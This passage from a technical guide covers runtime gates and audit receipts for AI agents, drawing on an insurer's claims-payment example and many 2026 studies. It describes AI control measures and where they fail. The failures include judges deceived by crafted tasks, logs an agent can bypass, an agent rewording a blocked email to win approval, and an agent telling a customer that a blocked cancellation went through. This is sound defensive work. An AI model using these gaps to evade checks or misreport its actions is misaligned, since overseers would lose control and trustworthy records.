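  "decision": "approve_payment",
  "manifest_digest": "sha256:4be1...",
  "recipient_account": "20417733",
  "rules_version": 7,
  "preconditions": {"claim_status": "open", "already_paid": 0},
  "approver": "claims-manager-3",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T17:00:00Z",
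  "one_time_number": "a81f..."
}
```

The preconditions are facts that must still be true when the output is sent. Teaching slides from UT Austin use the same method for an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The approval includes a digest of the questions and applies only if the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it.

SIP-RC, the model in *Beyond Object Validation*, turns these steps into five publication states: building, validated, frozen, verified and published. Recipients can use only a published release. If a file changes after the freeze, the release returns to "building", and approvals whose digest no longer matches become invalid. To publish, a program prepares the files in a temporary folder and renames the folder, so no one can open a half-finished package. The DRSS case shows the fault, but DRSS had only planned this remedy when the paper appeared, so the case does not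 show that it works.

Renaming a folder can't include a payment at an outside bank, so the insurer has to choose whether to pay or send the letter first. Paying first is probably better. If the process stops halfway, the customer has the money without the letter, which is easier to fix than a letter about money that never arrived.

*HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, separates approving an action from sending it. An approved action, such as a payment, gets one sending attempt. Immediately before sending, the system rechecks the approval and any holds, and permanently marks the attempt as used. If the program then crashes, nobody knows whether the payment went out, but a restarted program can't send it again automatically.

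A changed output needs a new approval even if the change looks harmless. In *ZeroGate* (2026), another system for controlling agents, even a smaller file requires a new pass if its fingerprint differs. Under this rule, the insurer's manager would have to approve the payment again if it fell from $4,200 to $4,100. This takes time, but the gate doesn't have to predict which changes the manager would accept.

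In *Guarded Commits* (2026), as in Das's design, the program that carries out the action does so only with a valid approval. Only that program holds the necessary credential. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) added two of the protections above, binding approvals to exact bytes and making them single-use, only after measurements showed that its system needed them.

### Whether the person saw the real action

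A claims manager reads a description of the payment, not its bytes. If the agent writes the description, the manager may approve a harmless summary while the digest belongs to a different action.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for preventing this:

- A trusted program describes the action from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security.
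- The agent can't change the approval screen or answer for the user.
- Nothing except the described action can run under that approval.

No program can fully explain every computer command, so the second condition can't be met in every case. Weng therefore lets the program report that it can't inspect an action, to keep dangerous actions from ever appearing safe.

The prototype describes commands and ties each approval to a digest of the command. In all three tests where the command changed after approval, it refused to run the new one, as a digest comparison should. This protection depends on the agent having no other way to run commands. Weng assumes this, and also that the approval screen is secure.

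Describing commands correctly was much harder. Weng tested the prototype on a public catalogue of 1,330 commands that show ways to misuse ordinary software tools. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, but about two-thirds of these flags meant only that it couldn't inspect the command. The other 10.0%, which all used tools on the prototype's trusted list, passed without a warning. A few of these were harmless steps, such as creating a folder.

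On 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype classified 87.0% of commands as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce the number of approval prompts but let more misuse through. With so many prompts, approval fatigue would probably undo much of the benefit. Weng did not test the prototype with live agents or human reviewers.

The insurer's task is easier because its payment tool accepts only a few fields with fixed meanings. Ordinary code can show the exact amount and account. This is a reason to give an agent a few narrow tools instead of one that runs any command.

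In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. Their program reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, shows them on a card outside the web page, and checks them again when the form is sent. Across the tested models, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases without the card and in none with it. With the card, the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A program simulated the user, so the test doesn't show whether people would read the card.

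Accurate information may not protect an approver who sees the agent's explanation next to it. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a trusted approval card gave no protection when a simulated approver relied on the agent's text, and it worked only when the explanation was absent. The insurer should therefore leave the agent's explanation off the manager's screen, or at least show it only after the manager has seen the payment details.

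### When an approved action has the wrong result

An unchanged, correctly described action can still do something nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update triggers a database routine that also creates a notification. The call matches the approval and the database reports success, but nobody approved the notification.

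Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes A with the actual changes E. There are three possible verdicts:

- Exact: the record of changes is complete, and E = A.
- Diverged: the record is complete, but E ≠ A.
- Indeterminate: the system can't establish that the record is complete.

In the invoice example, A contains one change and E contains two, so the verdict is "diverged". Repeated changes count separately, so paying twice doesn't match an approval to pay once.

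For a database, the check works as follows:

1. The application states the approved changes. The agent must not do this, because it would then be checking its own work.
2. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the action could change something.
3. It runs the action inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo.
4. It collects all the changes, including those made by automatic routines, and compares them with A.
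5. It saves the changes if they match and otherwise undoes them. It also records the verdict, so that later tasks don't continue as if a rejected action had succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues inserted faults into public test tasks, such as a missing entry, an altered value or an extra change:

| Test | Ordinary execution | Comparison method | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 faulty database runs | 27 saved | 27 saved by a rule that checks the call | 0 saved |
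| 117 faulty business runs | 117 saved | 117 saved by a system that undoes changes after a tool error | 0 saved |
| 618 correct business runs | 618 saved | 597 saved by the same system | 618 saved |

The rule that checks the call could not detect the 27 faults because they appeared only during execution. In a separate test, it stopped all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the call.

Another test used 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, but one action in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. A checker given only the request must treat both actions alike, so if it allows x of the harmless actions, it can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached this limit by allowing 8 harmless actions and stopping 30 harmful ones, so a more capable model couldn't do better without more information. EffectMatch's kind of check, which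 examines the result, allowed all 38 harmless actions and stopped all 38 harmful ones.

These results depend on somebody knowing the right outcome in advance. For 15 of the tasks, the researchers worked it out from the request, the data and the business rules. For the 618 correct runs, which covered 206 tasks, they used the saved result of an earlier correct run. The insurer's validator can calculate the sum, but somebody would still have to list every other change a payment should cause.

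The comparison added about 1 millisecond to the typical business task, excluding the language model's time. Checking the possible routes for changing the database raised the median time of one operation from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds.

An outside bank won't let the insurer try out a payment and undo it, so EffectMatch can only restrict the request beforehand and read the result afterwards. A mismatch stops the following steps but doesn't bring the money back. If the bank's reply gets lost, the verdict is "indeterminate", and the insurer should ask the bank what happened before trying again.

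The insurer therefore needs several protections:

| What goes wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the letter after approval | Digest, compared at sending |
| The agent changes the account number | Digest, if the manifest includes the payment instruction |
| The agent uses one approval twice | One-time number |
| The customer withdraws the claim | New database query before sending |
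| The claims department withdraws a clause | Rule version, compared at sending |
| A database routine sends an extra message | Comparison of actual and approved changes |
| The bank's reply never arrives | Query to the bank before another attempt |

### What a receipt has to contain

Months later, a customer or regulator may ask whether the gate handled a claim correctly. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

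One missing field can provably make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the insurer's receipts don't identify the approval for an $8,000 payment, they can't show whether the payment broke the limit, so the verdict should be "undecidable" rather than "compliant".

A receipt for the burst pipe claim could contain these fields:

| Field | Content | What an outsider can check with it |
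|---|---|---|
| Output | Digests of the letter, sheet and payment instruction | Whether these are the files that the gate examined |
| Rules | Version 7 and its digest | Which limits applied that day |
| Facts | Claim status, deductible and the time of each query | Whether the rules give the same answer again |
| Checks | Result of each rule, with the version of the checking program | Which rule caused a refusal |
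| Approval | The signed approval, if there was one | Who approved what |
| Decision | Release, change, hold or refuse, with the recipient and time | Whether the decision follows from the checks |
| Link and signature | Digest of the previous receipt, gate's signature | Whether someone altered the record later |

The outsider verifies the signatures, checks the files against their digests and applies the same version of the rules to the recorded facts. The insurer must therefore keep the files and old rules as well as the receipts. A model-based check can give different results on the same input, so its receipt should record the model's version and verdict. The outsider can then confirm how the gate used the verdict, but not whether the verdict was right.

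The gate has to record the rules when it decides. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, copies the policy's digest from the record made at the time of the decision and never recalculates it from the current file. Otherwise, a payment approved under version 7 of the policy could seem to break version 8.

Krausz (2026), in "The verification.\* Constraint Family", proposes signed receipts from which a recipient can recompute a decision to "act" or "halt". Each receipt identifies the version of the rules and can also contain digests of the evidence, since a web address doesn't preserve the evidence if the page changes. A check that crashed must be recorded as a failure of the checker, not as a finding about the claim. This would stop the insurer from treating a customer's claim as invalid because of a database outage.

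Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a gate for tool calls, to show that such records are practical. Aegis produced signed receipts linked by digests, blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay stayed within 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. This delay is small compared with the seconds that a model often takes to respond. It covers the whole process of intercepting and checking a call, so we don't know how much time the receipts alone add.

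The gate should save a receipt before it releases the output and add the outcome afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 90 runs stopped after saving the correct result but before recording success, and later tasks halted in every case. Somebody has to resolve such cases, but halting is safer than letting a restarted program proceed as if nothing had happened and pay again.

### What a valid log can leave out

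Linking each receipt to the previous one reveals changes and gaps in the middle of the log, but not entries missing from the end. *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, notes that its log still passes verification after someone deletes the latest entries, or all of them. The insurer could regularly send the newest digest to an outside party, who would notice if the log later became shorter.

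The log also can't show actions that were never recorded in it. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a signed log verifies correctly and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The insurer can look for such gaps by comparing its receipts with the bank's list of payments, and it should give the agent an account that nobody else uses.

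The strength of a signed record as evidence also depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a signature from inside the agent's own process as the weakest option. A signature from a separate program run by the same company is better, and one from an independent witness is better still. The bank's signed confirmation is therefore stronger evidence of a payment than the insurer's receipt.

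### Recording refusals

A log of only released outputs can't show how often the gate refuses, or whether it works at all. It also omits earlier attempts that were blocked. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the policy.

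Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a record format for AI systems that refuse to generate content. SCITT is an architecture for publishing signed statements in a log that issues proof of each entry. In the August revision, the system records an attempt before any safety check begins, so it can't log only the requests that turned out to be safe. Each attempt must then have exactly one outcome:

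attempts = refusals + generated outputs + errors

Suppose the insurer applies this to its gate and records 1,000 attempts, 960 releases, 37 refusals and 2 errors. One attempt has no outcome. It may be waiting for a claims manager, or part of the log may be missing. The auditor has to match each attempt to its outcome, because the totals could be equal even if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none.

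Kamimura acknowledges that the format can't detect an attempt the system never logged. A set of refusals that looks complete therefore doesn't prove that nothing else went out.

In related work, *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a signed record of how a system responded to a series of test attacks. *Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) proposes receipts that others can verify without trusting the operator of a central log.

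All four proposals are Internet-Drafts by individuals. None is a standard, and their formats may change:

| Draft | Subject | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | Signed decisions on access | 30 December 2026 |
| Sabey | Refusals during test attacks | 22 January 2027 |
| Krausz | Decisions to act or halt | 4 April 2027 |
| Kamimura, October revision | Refusals to generate content | 27 April 2027 |

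The insurer can borrow their fields now, but it should store a format version in each receipt and avoid depending on any one draft.

### Keeping the secret out of the log

If the gate blocks a letter because it describes another customer's illness, copying that description into the log would disclose the illness to everyone who can read the log. The reason for a refusal should identify the rule and the location but not repeat the content, for example "customer_data: letter, paragraph 3". *Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. Its refusals name the boundary that the command would cross but don't quote secret values, so the agent still has enough information to choose another approach.

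Kamimura's format stores a digest of the request instead of its text. The digest hides a long, unpredictable text well, but someone can recover a short or predictable one by guessing. An eight-digit claim number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can compute all their digests within minutes. A standard letter in which only the claim number is unknown is just as easy to guess.

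Kamimura suggests restricting access to the records, limiting the number of queries and deleting records after a set time. The insurer could also use HMAC, the keyed digest described earlier, and store the key separately. Someone who stole the log then couldn't test guesses, but an auditor would need the key to match a letter with its record.

To check whether a refusal was correct, an auditor still has to read the refused letter. The insurer can keep the letter encrypted in a separate store that only a few reviewers can open, and delete it after the complaints period ends. After that, the receipt can still show that the gate refused a letter and which rule it applied, but nobody can check whether the letter broke that rule.

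## Testing a gate before relying on it

Receipts record what the gate decided. To find out how often the gate is wrong, the insurer has to test it on outputs for which somebody already knows the right decision.

### What to measure

Accuracy alone is a poor measure. If 1% of outputs break a rule, a gate that releases everything is 99% accurate. The insurer needs six figures instead:

| Measure | Definition |
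|---|---|
| Missed violations | Share of forbidden outputs that the gate releases |
| False blocks | Share of acceptable outputs that the gate refuses |
| Precision of each rule | Share of the rule's blocks that are right |
| Completed correct tasks | Share of tasks that end with the right result and no violation |
| Delay | Time the gate adds, both typically and in the slowest 5% of cases |
| Cost | Computation and staff time per output |

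Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 break a rule, and a check catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs:

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged outputs break a rule, so the precision is about 31%. Because there are 99 acceptable outputs for every violation, the check's low error rate on acceptable outputs still produces more false blocks than correct ones. The same check would have a precision of 98% on a test set where half the outputs break a rule, so a vendor's precision figure from such a set is a poor guide to the check's precision on the insurer's letters.

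Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise precision to 82%. Catching every violation would raise it only to 34%, but would also stop the ten violations that now get through.

False blocks also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps and the gate wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable steps, the chance that it interrupts a run with no violations is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they may cluster in fewer runs, because an agent that uses an unusual phrase once may use it again. Assuming independence, the gate could wrongly block only about 0.1% of steps if it is to interrupt at most 5% of clean runs.

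### How many test cases are enough

If a gate makes no errors on n independent test cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the gate misses fewer than 1% of violations therefore takes about 300 violations without a miss. Showing that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of acceptable steps takes about 3,000 such steps without a false block.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) shows why a small test with no failures can mislead. It tested a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the judge let through none of 40 standard unsafe tasks. By the formula above, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 7.5%. The judge then let through 7 of 30 tasks designed to deceive it, so the type of test case mattered even more than the number.

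The insurer can test the gate by taking good packages and inserting one fault into each, such as a withdrawn clause or another customer's policy number. This is more efficient than looking for missed violations in released outputs, where they are rare. In the example, only 10 of the 9,712 released outputs break a rule, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 73% of the time. Random samples are still useful because they can contain faults that nobody thought to insert.

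### Four gates on airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues measured most of these things in their airline study, where four small gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gates enforced the rules on which bookings a customer may cancel and how many bags are free, kept the number of passengers fixed, and required the agent to read a record before altering it.

The repetition used new random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and 15 runs per task instead of five. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

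The average doesn't show how unreliable the agent was. It succeeded in all five runs on only 8.0% of the tasks without gates and 26.0% with them. A customer gets only one run, so consistency matters as much as the average.

To check whether the gates caused the improvement, Reddy and colleagues separated the tasks by whether any gate had fired. The success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate had fired, and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, where the increase could be due to chance. If both groups had improved equally, something other than the gates might have been responsible.

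They also examined each rule separately, including a fifth that they left out of the final set. A block counted as right if the reference solution to the task also avoided the blocked change:

| Rule | Blocks | Right | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
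| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation rule was the only one whose removal lowered success. Removing the passenger rule raised success, even though all nine of its blocks were right, so a precise rule doesn't necessarily help the agent finish its work. The differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error for them. The method may also overstate the rules' precision, since it counts a block as right even if the blocked change was merely unnecessary.

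In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The smaller models handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's claims. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked a forbidden change, but the agent never found a permitted way to help the customer and failed all five runs.

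The 10.4-point gain with GPT-5.2 is less certain. It was not repeated, and its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Three tasks in which gates fired had worse results than before. The researchers had chosen the rules using the smaller model, and they warn that rules tuned on one model may block too much on another.

### Where the gates added little

Unlike the airline's booking tools, the tools in a simulated shop from the same family of tests rejected most forbidden requests themselves. A gate there repeats a check the tool already makes, and the agent gets an error message either way.

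The success rate in the shop fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference could be due to chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug in their gates, which blocked corrected requests that the shop's tools would have accepted. On a third benchmark, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed never fired in 200 cases.

The insurer should therefore first find out which requests its tools already reject. If the payment service enforces the $5,000 limit for every caller, a second copy of the limit in the gate will rarely catch anything, though it may guard against a fault in the payment service. With two copies, whoever changes the limit has to change both, or the gate will block payments that the service allows.

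The choice of test tasks also affects the result. The gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks with many errors of the kind the gates prevent, compared with 12.4 points on all 50 tasks. The larger figure shows what the gates can do when violations are common.

The study's rules and test tasks come from the same airline policy, and the repetition used new seeds on the same tasks. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much as the gates did. Some of the gain may also come from the reasons the gates give the agent when they refuse.

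The gates check the agent's tool calls, not its final text. If a gate blocks a cancellation, the agent could still tell the customer that the booking was cancelled. The insurer needs separate test cases for its letters, including letters that describe a payment the gate has blocked.

### When a model makes the decision

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested gates based on language models for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each gate receives the user's instruction, the screen and the proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and blocks the last two.

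People labelled 324 actions for the test. The best gate, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. It did better than this at deciding what to block, because mislabelling an unsafe action as "unrelated" still blocks it. Its published scores imply that it released about 10% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked about 4% of the good ones.

The researchers then tested whole tasks. They took 40 computer tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and made 45 versions in which the easiest method does some harm. In one version, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should keep.

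| Outcome in 45 tasks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after repeated blocks | Not applicable | 2 (4.4%) |

The gate made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. A difference of two unsafe runs could easily be due to chance.

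The results for single actions help explain why the gate had so little effect. It labelled every action from ordinary tasks correctly, but only half of the 58 actions from the modified tasks. The details that misled the agent seem to have misled the gate too. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the comparison shows why the insurer has to test the gate on whole claims as well as single outputs.

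A gate's score on one benchmark may not apply to another. DeAction, for example, had an accuracy of 84% on its designers' own benchmark. With the same underlying model, its accuracy was 58% on the actions in *OSGuard*, and it recognised only 21% of the unsafe ones.

False block rates can vary just as much. The language-model judge that Lun and colleagues compared with MIRROR blocked harmless outputs on only one of the two agent frameworks, where it blocked 10.2% of them on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% and 44.2% on two sets of coding tasks. It reduced successful message tampering to almost nothing on both frameworks, so anyone who measured only successful attacks would have rated it equally good on both.

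MIRROR blocks a good message if too many honest routes fail. Lun and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or the delay MIRROR adds, which they consider its main overhead. An operator would have to test both on separate networks.

### Delay and cost

Evaluating a rule is often only a small part of the delay. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, a gate written in ordinary code took 0.4 milliseconds to decide, but extracting the facts it used brought the total to 200 milliseconds. The GPT-5.4 judge took about 4.5 seconds.

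Averages can also hide slow cases. *StateMirror* (2026) checks a coding agent's tool calls against the files and programs that exist. Its median time was 1.5 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of checks took at least 307 milliseconds. The language-model judges in the comparison had median times of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds and used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action, while StateMirror used none. At the judges' speed, checking 50 steps would take 12 to 15 minutes. The insurer could accept that delay for a letter that goes out the next day, but not in a chat.

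The delay may depend on the agent's own model too. *MENTOR* (2026) timed several guards with four models on a set of operations tasks. DynaGuard added two to three seconds per proposed call with three of the models, but 46 seconds with the fourth, Qwen3.6. Progent added 30 to 35 seconds with all four. AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, added almost nothing with three models and about seven seconds with Qwen3.6. A guard may therefore also change how long the agent spends on each call, so the insurer should time the complete system.

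### Testing that the rules are in force

A well-tested gate gives no protection if the running program never loaded its rules. Companies that use Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, can control it with a central settings file. In September 2026 GitHub released a validator for this file, according to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by Convective, which sells AI services. GitHub's reason, as quoted in the post, is that malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced."

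Even a valid file may not reach every program. GitHub (2026) describes any Copilot program outside a company's policy as a gap, and according to a GitHub reference page, coverage differs between Copilot's two cloud environments. Companies can also list files that Copilot must not use. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that the desktop app and the command-line tool "now respect" these lists. The announcement doesn't explain how the two programs treated listed files before, so a company that had relied on its list would have needed to test each program.

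A gate can also receive new rules late. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the settings from the server when a user signs in and refreshes them every hour. If the insurer's gates worked this way, a clause that the claims department withdrew at noon could still appear in a letter at 12:50.

VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, a guide to Microsoft's code editor, directs administrators to troubleshooting for three kinds of problem: the settings didn't arrive, the account isn't eligible for them, or the program doesn't enforce them as expected. The insurer can look for similar faults with these tests:

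1. **Compare the rules.** Ask every running gate for the digest of the rules it has loaded, and compare it with the digest of the current signed manifest.
2. **Send a good package.** Use an invented claim and a test bank account. The gate must release it, since a gate that blocks everything would pass all the other tests.
3. **Send the same package with one fault.** Do this for every rule and every exit. The receipt must name the expected rule, and the receiving system must have received nothing.
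4. **Remove something the gate needs.** Disconnect the customer database or delete the list of clauses. The gate must hold the output.
5. **Change a rule.** Sign a new version and measure how long it takes until every gate applies it.

The third test works only if the faulty package differs from the good one in exactly one way. If the insurer tests the payment limit with a $42,000 payment to an account that doesn't exist, the payment may fail because of the account, even if the limit isn't being enforced.

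Convective similarly recommends starting a new session after each change, checking which rules it loaded, and then trying forbidden actions from a saved script. The script should also run after software updates, because an update can disable a rule that worked before. Convective also advises checking whether a tool continues without protection when it can't apply a rule. It says Copilot's desktop app reports an error and stops when it can't start its local sandbox, but this sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions.

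### From logging to blocking

The insurer can introduce each rule in four stages. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 outputs a day and the claims department has time to review 20 of them carefully. Reasonable thresholds might then be:

| Stage | What happens | Move to the next stage when |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | The gate records its verdict, and the existing manual checks continue | All the tests above pass, and at least 99.9% of outputs get a verdict within the time limit |
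| Review samples | Staff judge flagged and unflagged outputs without seeing the verdicts | The rule catches at least 90% of 300 inserted faults, and the gate flags at most 2% of outputs |
| Warn | An employee sees the gate's finding and decides whether to release the output | Staff uphold at least 95% of warnings from deterministic rules, and blocking doesn't reduce correct tasks in a simulation |
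| Block | The gate refuses the output or holds it for a person | Return to warnings if false blocks exceed 1% in a week, and stop releases if a test fault gets through |

These numbers are illustrative, and another organisation would need its own. The 2% limit is based on the 20 reviews a day. The check in the first example flags 288 of 10,000 outputs, or 2.9%, so it would stay in the second stage. If the insurer halved the false flags to 1%, the check would flag 189 outputs, or 1.9%, and could move to the next stage.

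A 90% catch rate is too low for a deterministic rule. Code that compares three amounts should find every inserted mismatch, so a single miss means the code has a bug. For a model-based check on letters, 90% may be acceptable if other protections remain. The precision threshold in the third stage applies only to deterministic rules, because a model-based check can be worthwhile even if most of the letters it holds turn out to be acceptable.

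During the first two stages the gate stops nothing, so the insurer can't yet let the agent pay customers on its own. The payment limit is an exception and should block from the first day. The rule is exact, and a false block only delays a payment. If the gate logged a mistaken $42,000 payment without stopping it, the insurer could lose the money.

Reviewers in the second stage shouldn't see the gate's verdict because it might influence their own. They should also record which rule they think an output breaks. A letter that the gate flags for the wrong reason counts as a correct block in the totals, but the rule that flagged it may need fixing.

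Logs can't show how the agent behaves after a refusal. The bug in the simulated shop blocked corrected requests, which an agent makes only after its first attempt is refused. The third-stage simulation therefore has to run whole claims with blocking turned on and compare the number of correct results with the number from runs in which the gate only logs.

Once the gate starts blocking outputs, the insurer should keep reviewing samples of both blocked and released outputs. A new agent model may make different mistakes, and a new type of claim may contain wording that the checks were never tested on. After either change, the insurer should rerun the tests and return the model-based checks to the second stage. A person should approve the affected outputs until the checks meet the thresholds again.

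## What a gate before delivery cannot catch

A gate can pass every test in the previous section and still release harmful outputs. Some of these failures are engineering gaps, which the insurer can close by giving the gate a longer memory, more facts or an earlier place in the process. Others are limits of principle, which no gate with the same information could overcome.

| What gets through | Kind of limit | Best reply |
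|---|---|---|
| Harm spread over several outputs | Engineering gap, if somebody knows which totals matter | Keep a record of earlier outputs |
| Leaks that one output doesn't reveal | Principle, for a gate that sees only the output | Track where the data came from |
| Harm that lies in the meaning | Principle in some settings | Put as much as possible into fields that code can check |
| False facts in the right form | Principle, without a second source | Compare them with independent records |
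| Harm that no rule mentions | Principle, since nobody can prove a list of rules complete | Refuse whatever no rule allows |
| Effects before the check | Mostly an engineering gap | Check earlier, or rehearse first |

### Harm spread over several outputs

Suppose the insurer's agent makes five payments of $4,900 to the same account in one day. Each is under the $5,000 limit, so a gate that checks each payment alone releases all five, and the account receives $24,500. A gate that records earlier payments can also enforce a daily limit of $10,000 per account. It releases the first two payments, which total $9,800, and blocks the third, which would bring the total to $14,700.

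Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, generalise this idea. They write each rule as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ) with four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class.
- P is the path, the list of steps the agent has completed in this task.
- s\* is the step the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents.

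The function returns the probability that the next step breaks the rule. Ordinary access permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of step, so they can't express a daily limit. The gate can add up the five payments from P if one task contains them all, but it needs Σ if they belong to five claims or come from five agents.

The same method covers combinations of different steps. Reading a confidential database and emailing an outside address may each be fine, but together they could leak data. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example rules scores an external message by dividing the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has read so far by the highest possible sensitivity. If the most sensitive data it has read is rated 3 on a scale that ends at 4, any external message scores 0.75.

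The gate can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path at every step, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved the task, and today's total for each account. But it has to observe every relevant step before the step takes effect. Kaptein and colleagues name two blind spots. A script that runs as one step can contain many actions, and nobody has settled how much of a helper agent's path should count towards the agent that delegated the work.

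The gate has to check and update a running total in one indivisible operation, as it does with one-time numbers. Otherwise two copies of the gate could each read a total of $4,900 and approve another $4,900, and the account would receive $14,700.

The scores need care too. Kaptein and colleagues combine several rules into the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

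With 20 rules that each return 5%, the combined value v is about 64%, so the gate might block a step that no single rule rates above 5%. The limit on an organisation's total risk can instead undercount risk, because it includes only the score of each task's last step. An external email that scored 0.4 would add nothing to the total if the agent finished with a harmless step.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. All three authors work for Kyvvu, which is developing such a gate, and they acknowledge that its scores so far represent severity rather than measured probabilities.

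A limit on total payments catches only the patterns that its author anticipated. Payments of $9,800 a day would stay within the daily limit and still reach $49,000 in a five-day week. A weekly limit would catch those, but legitimate payments can also exceed a limit, since a plumber who repaired three homes may be owed $14,700. The insurer should therefore hold payments that exceed a cumulative limit until a person reviews them, instead of refusing them automatically.

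### Leaks that one output does not reveal

Suppose the agent reads a neighbour's file while handling the burst pipe claim, and then writes to the customer, "We need to inspect your flat before we can pay." The sentence doesn't mention the neighbour, and it reveals nothing about anyone if the agent writes it to every customer. But if the agent writes it only when the neighbour is under investigation for fraud, a customer who knows the agent does this can infer the investigation.

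When there is an investigation, two agents, one of each kind, can write the same letter. A gate that checks only the letter must pass both or block both, so it will be wrong about one of them. The agents differ in the letter each would have written if there had been no investigation. That letter doesn't exist, so no check of a single output can find every leak of this kind.

Computer scientists call the missing property noninterference. If f(x, s) is the output for public information x and secret s, the property requires

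f(x, s) = f(x, s′)

for every x and every pair of secrets s and s′. A language model may write different letters from the same information, so Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compare the probabilities of the possible outputs instead. Their version of the property makes one exception, which is that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. A refusal can therefore reveal something as well, if the gate refuses only when the secret has a certain value.

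The insurer could run the agent again with a different file for the neighbour and compare the letters. But this tests only one alternative file, and the wording may differ by chance.

Information-flow control avoids the comparison by checking whether an output could depend on a secret, rather than whether it does. As in Tether, every piece of data carries a label, but here the label records who may read the data and whether an outsider could have altered them. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If claims staff and the customer may read the customer's file, but only claims staff may read the neighbour's, then only claims staff may read a letter based on both. The gate therefore blocks the letter from going to the customer, which prevents a leak but also blocks letters that reveal nothing from the neighbour's file.

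### How FIDES and CaMeL track data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which checks labels before each tool call. FIDES allows a call with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it, and allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read the data in it.

If the agent read every document directly, its labels would soon block most actions. FIDES therefore stores restricted data in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without seeing their content. A second model, which has no tools, can read a variable and answer a question about it, if necessary with only "yes" or "no".

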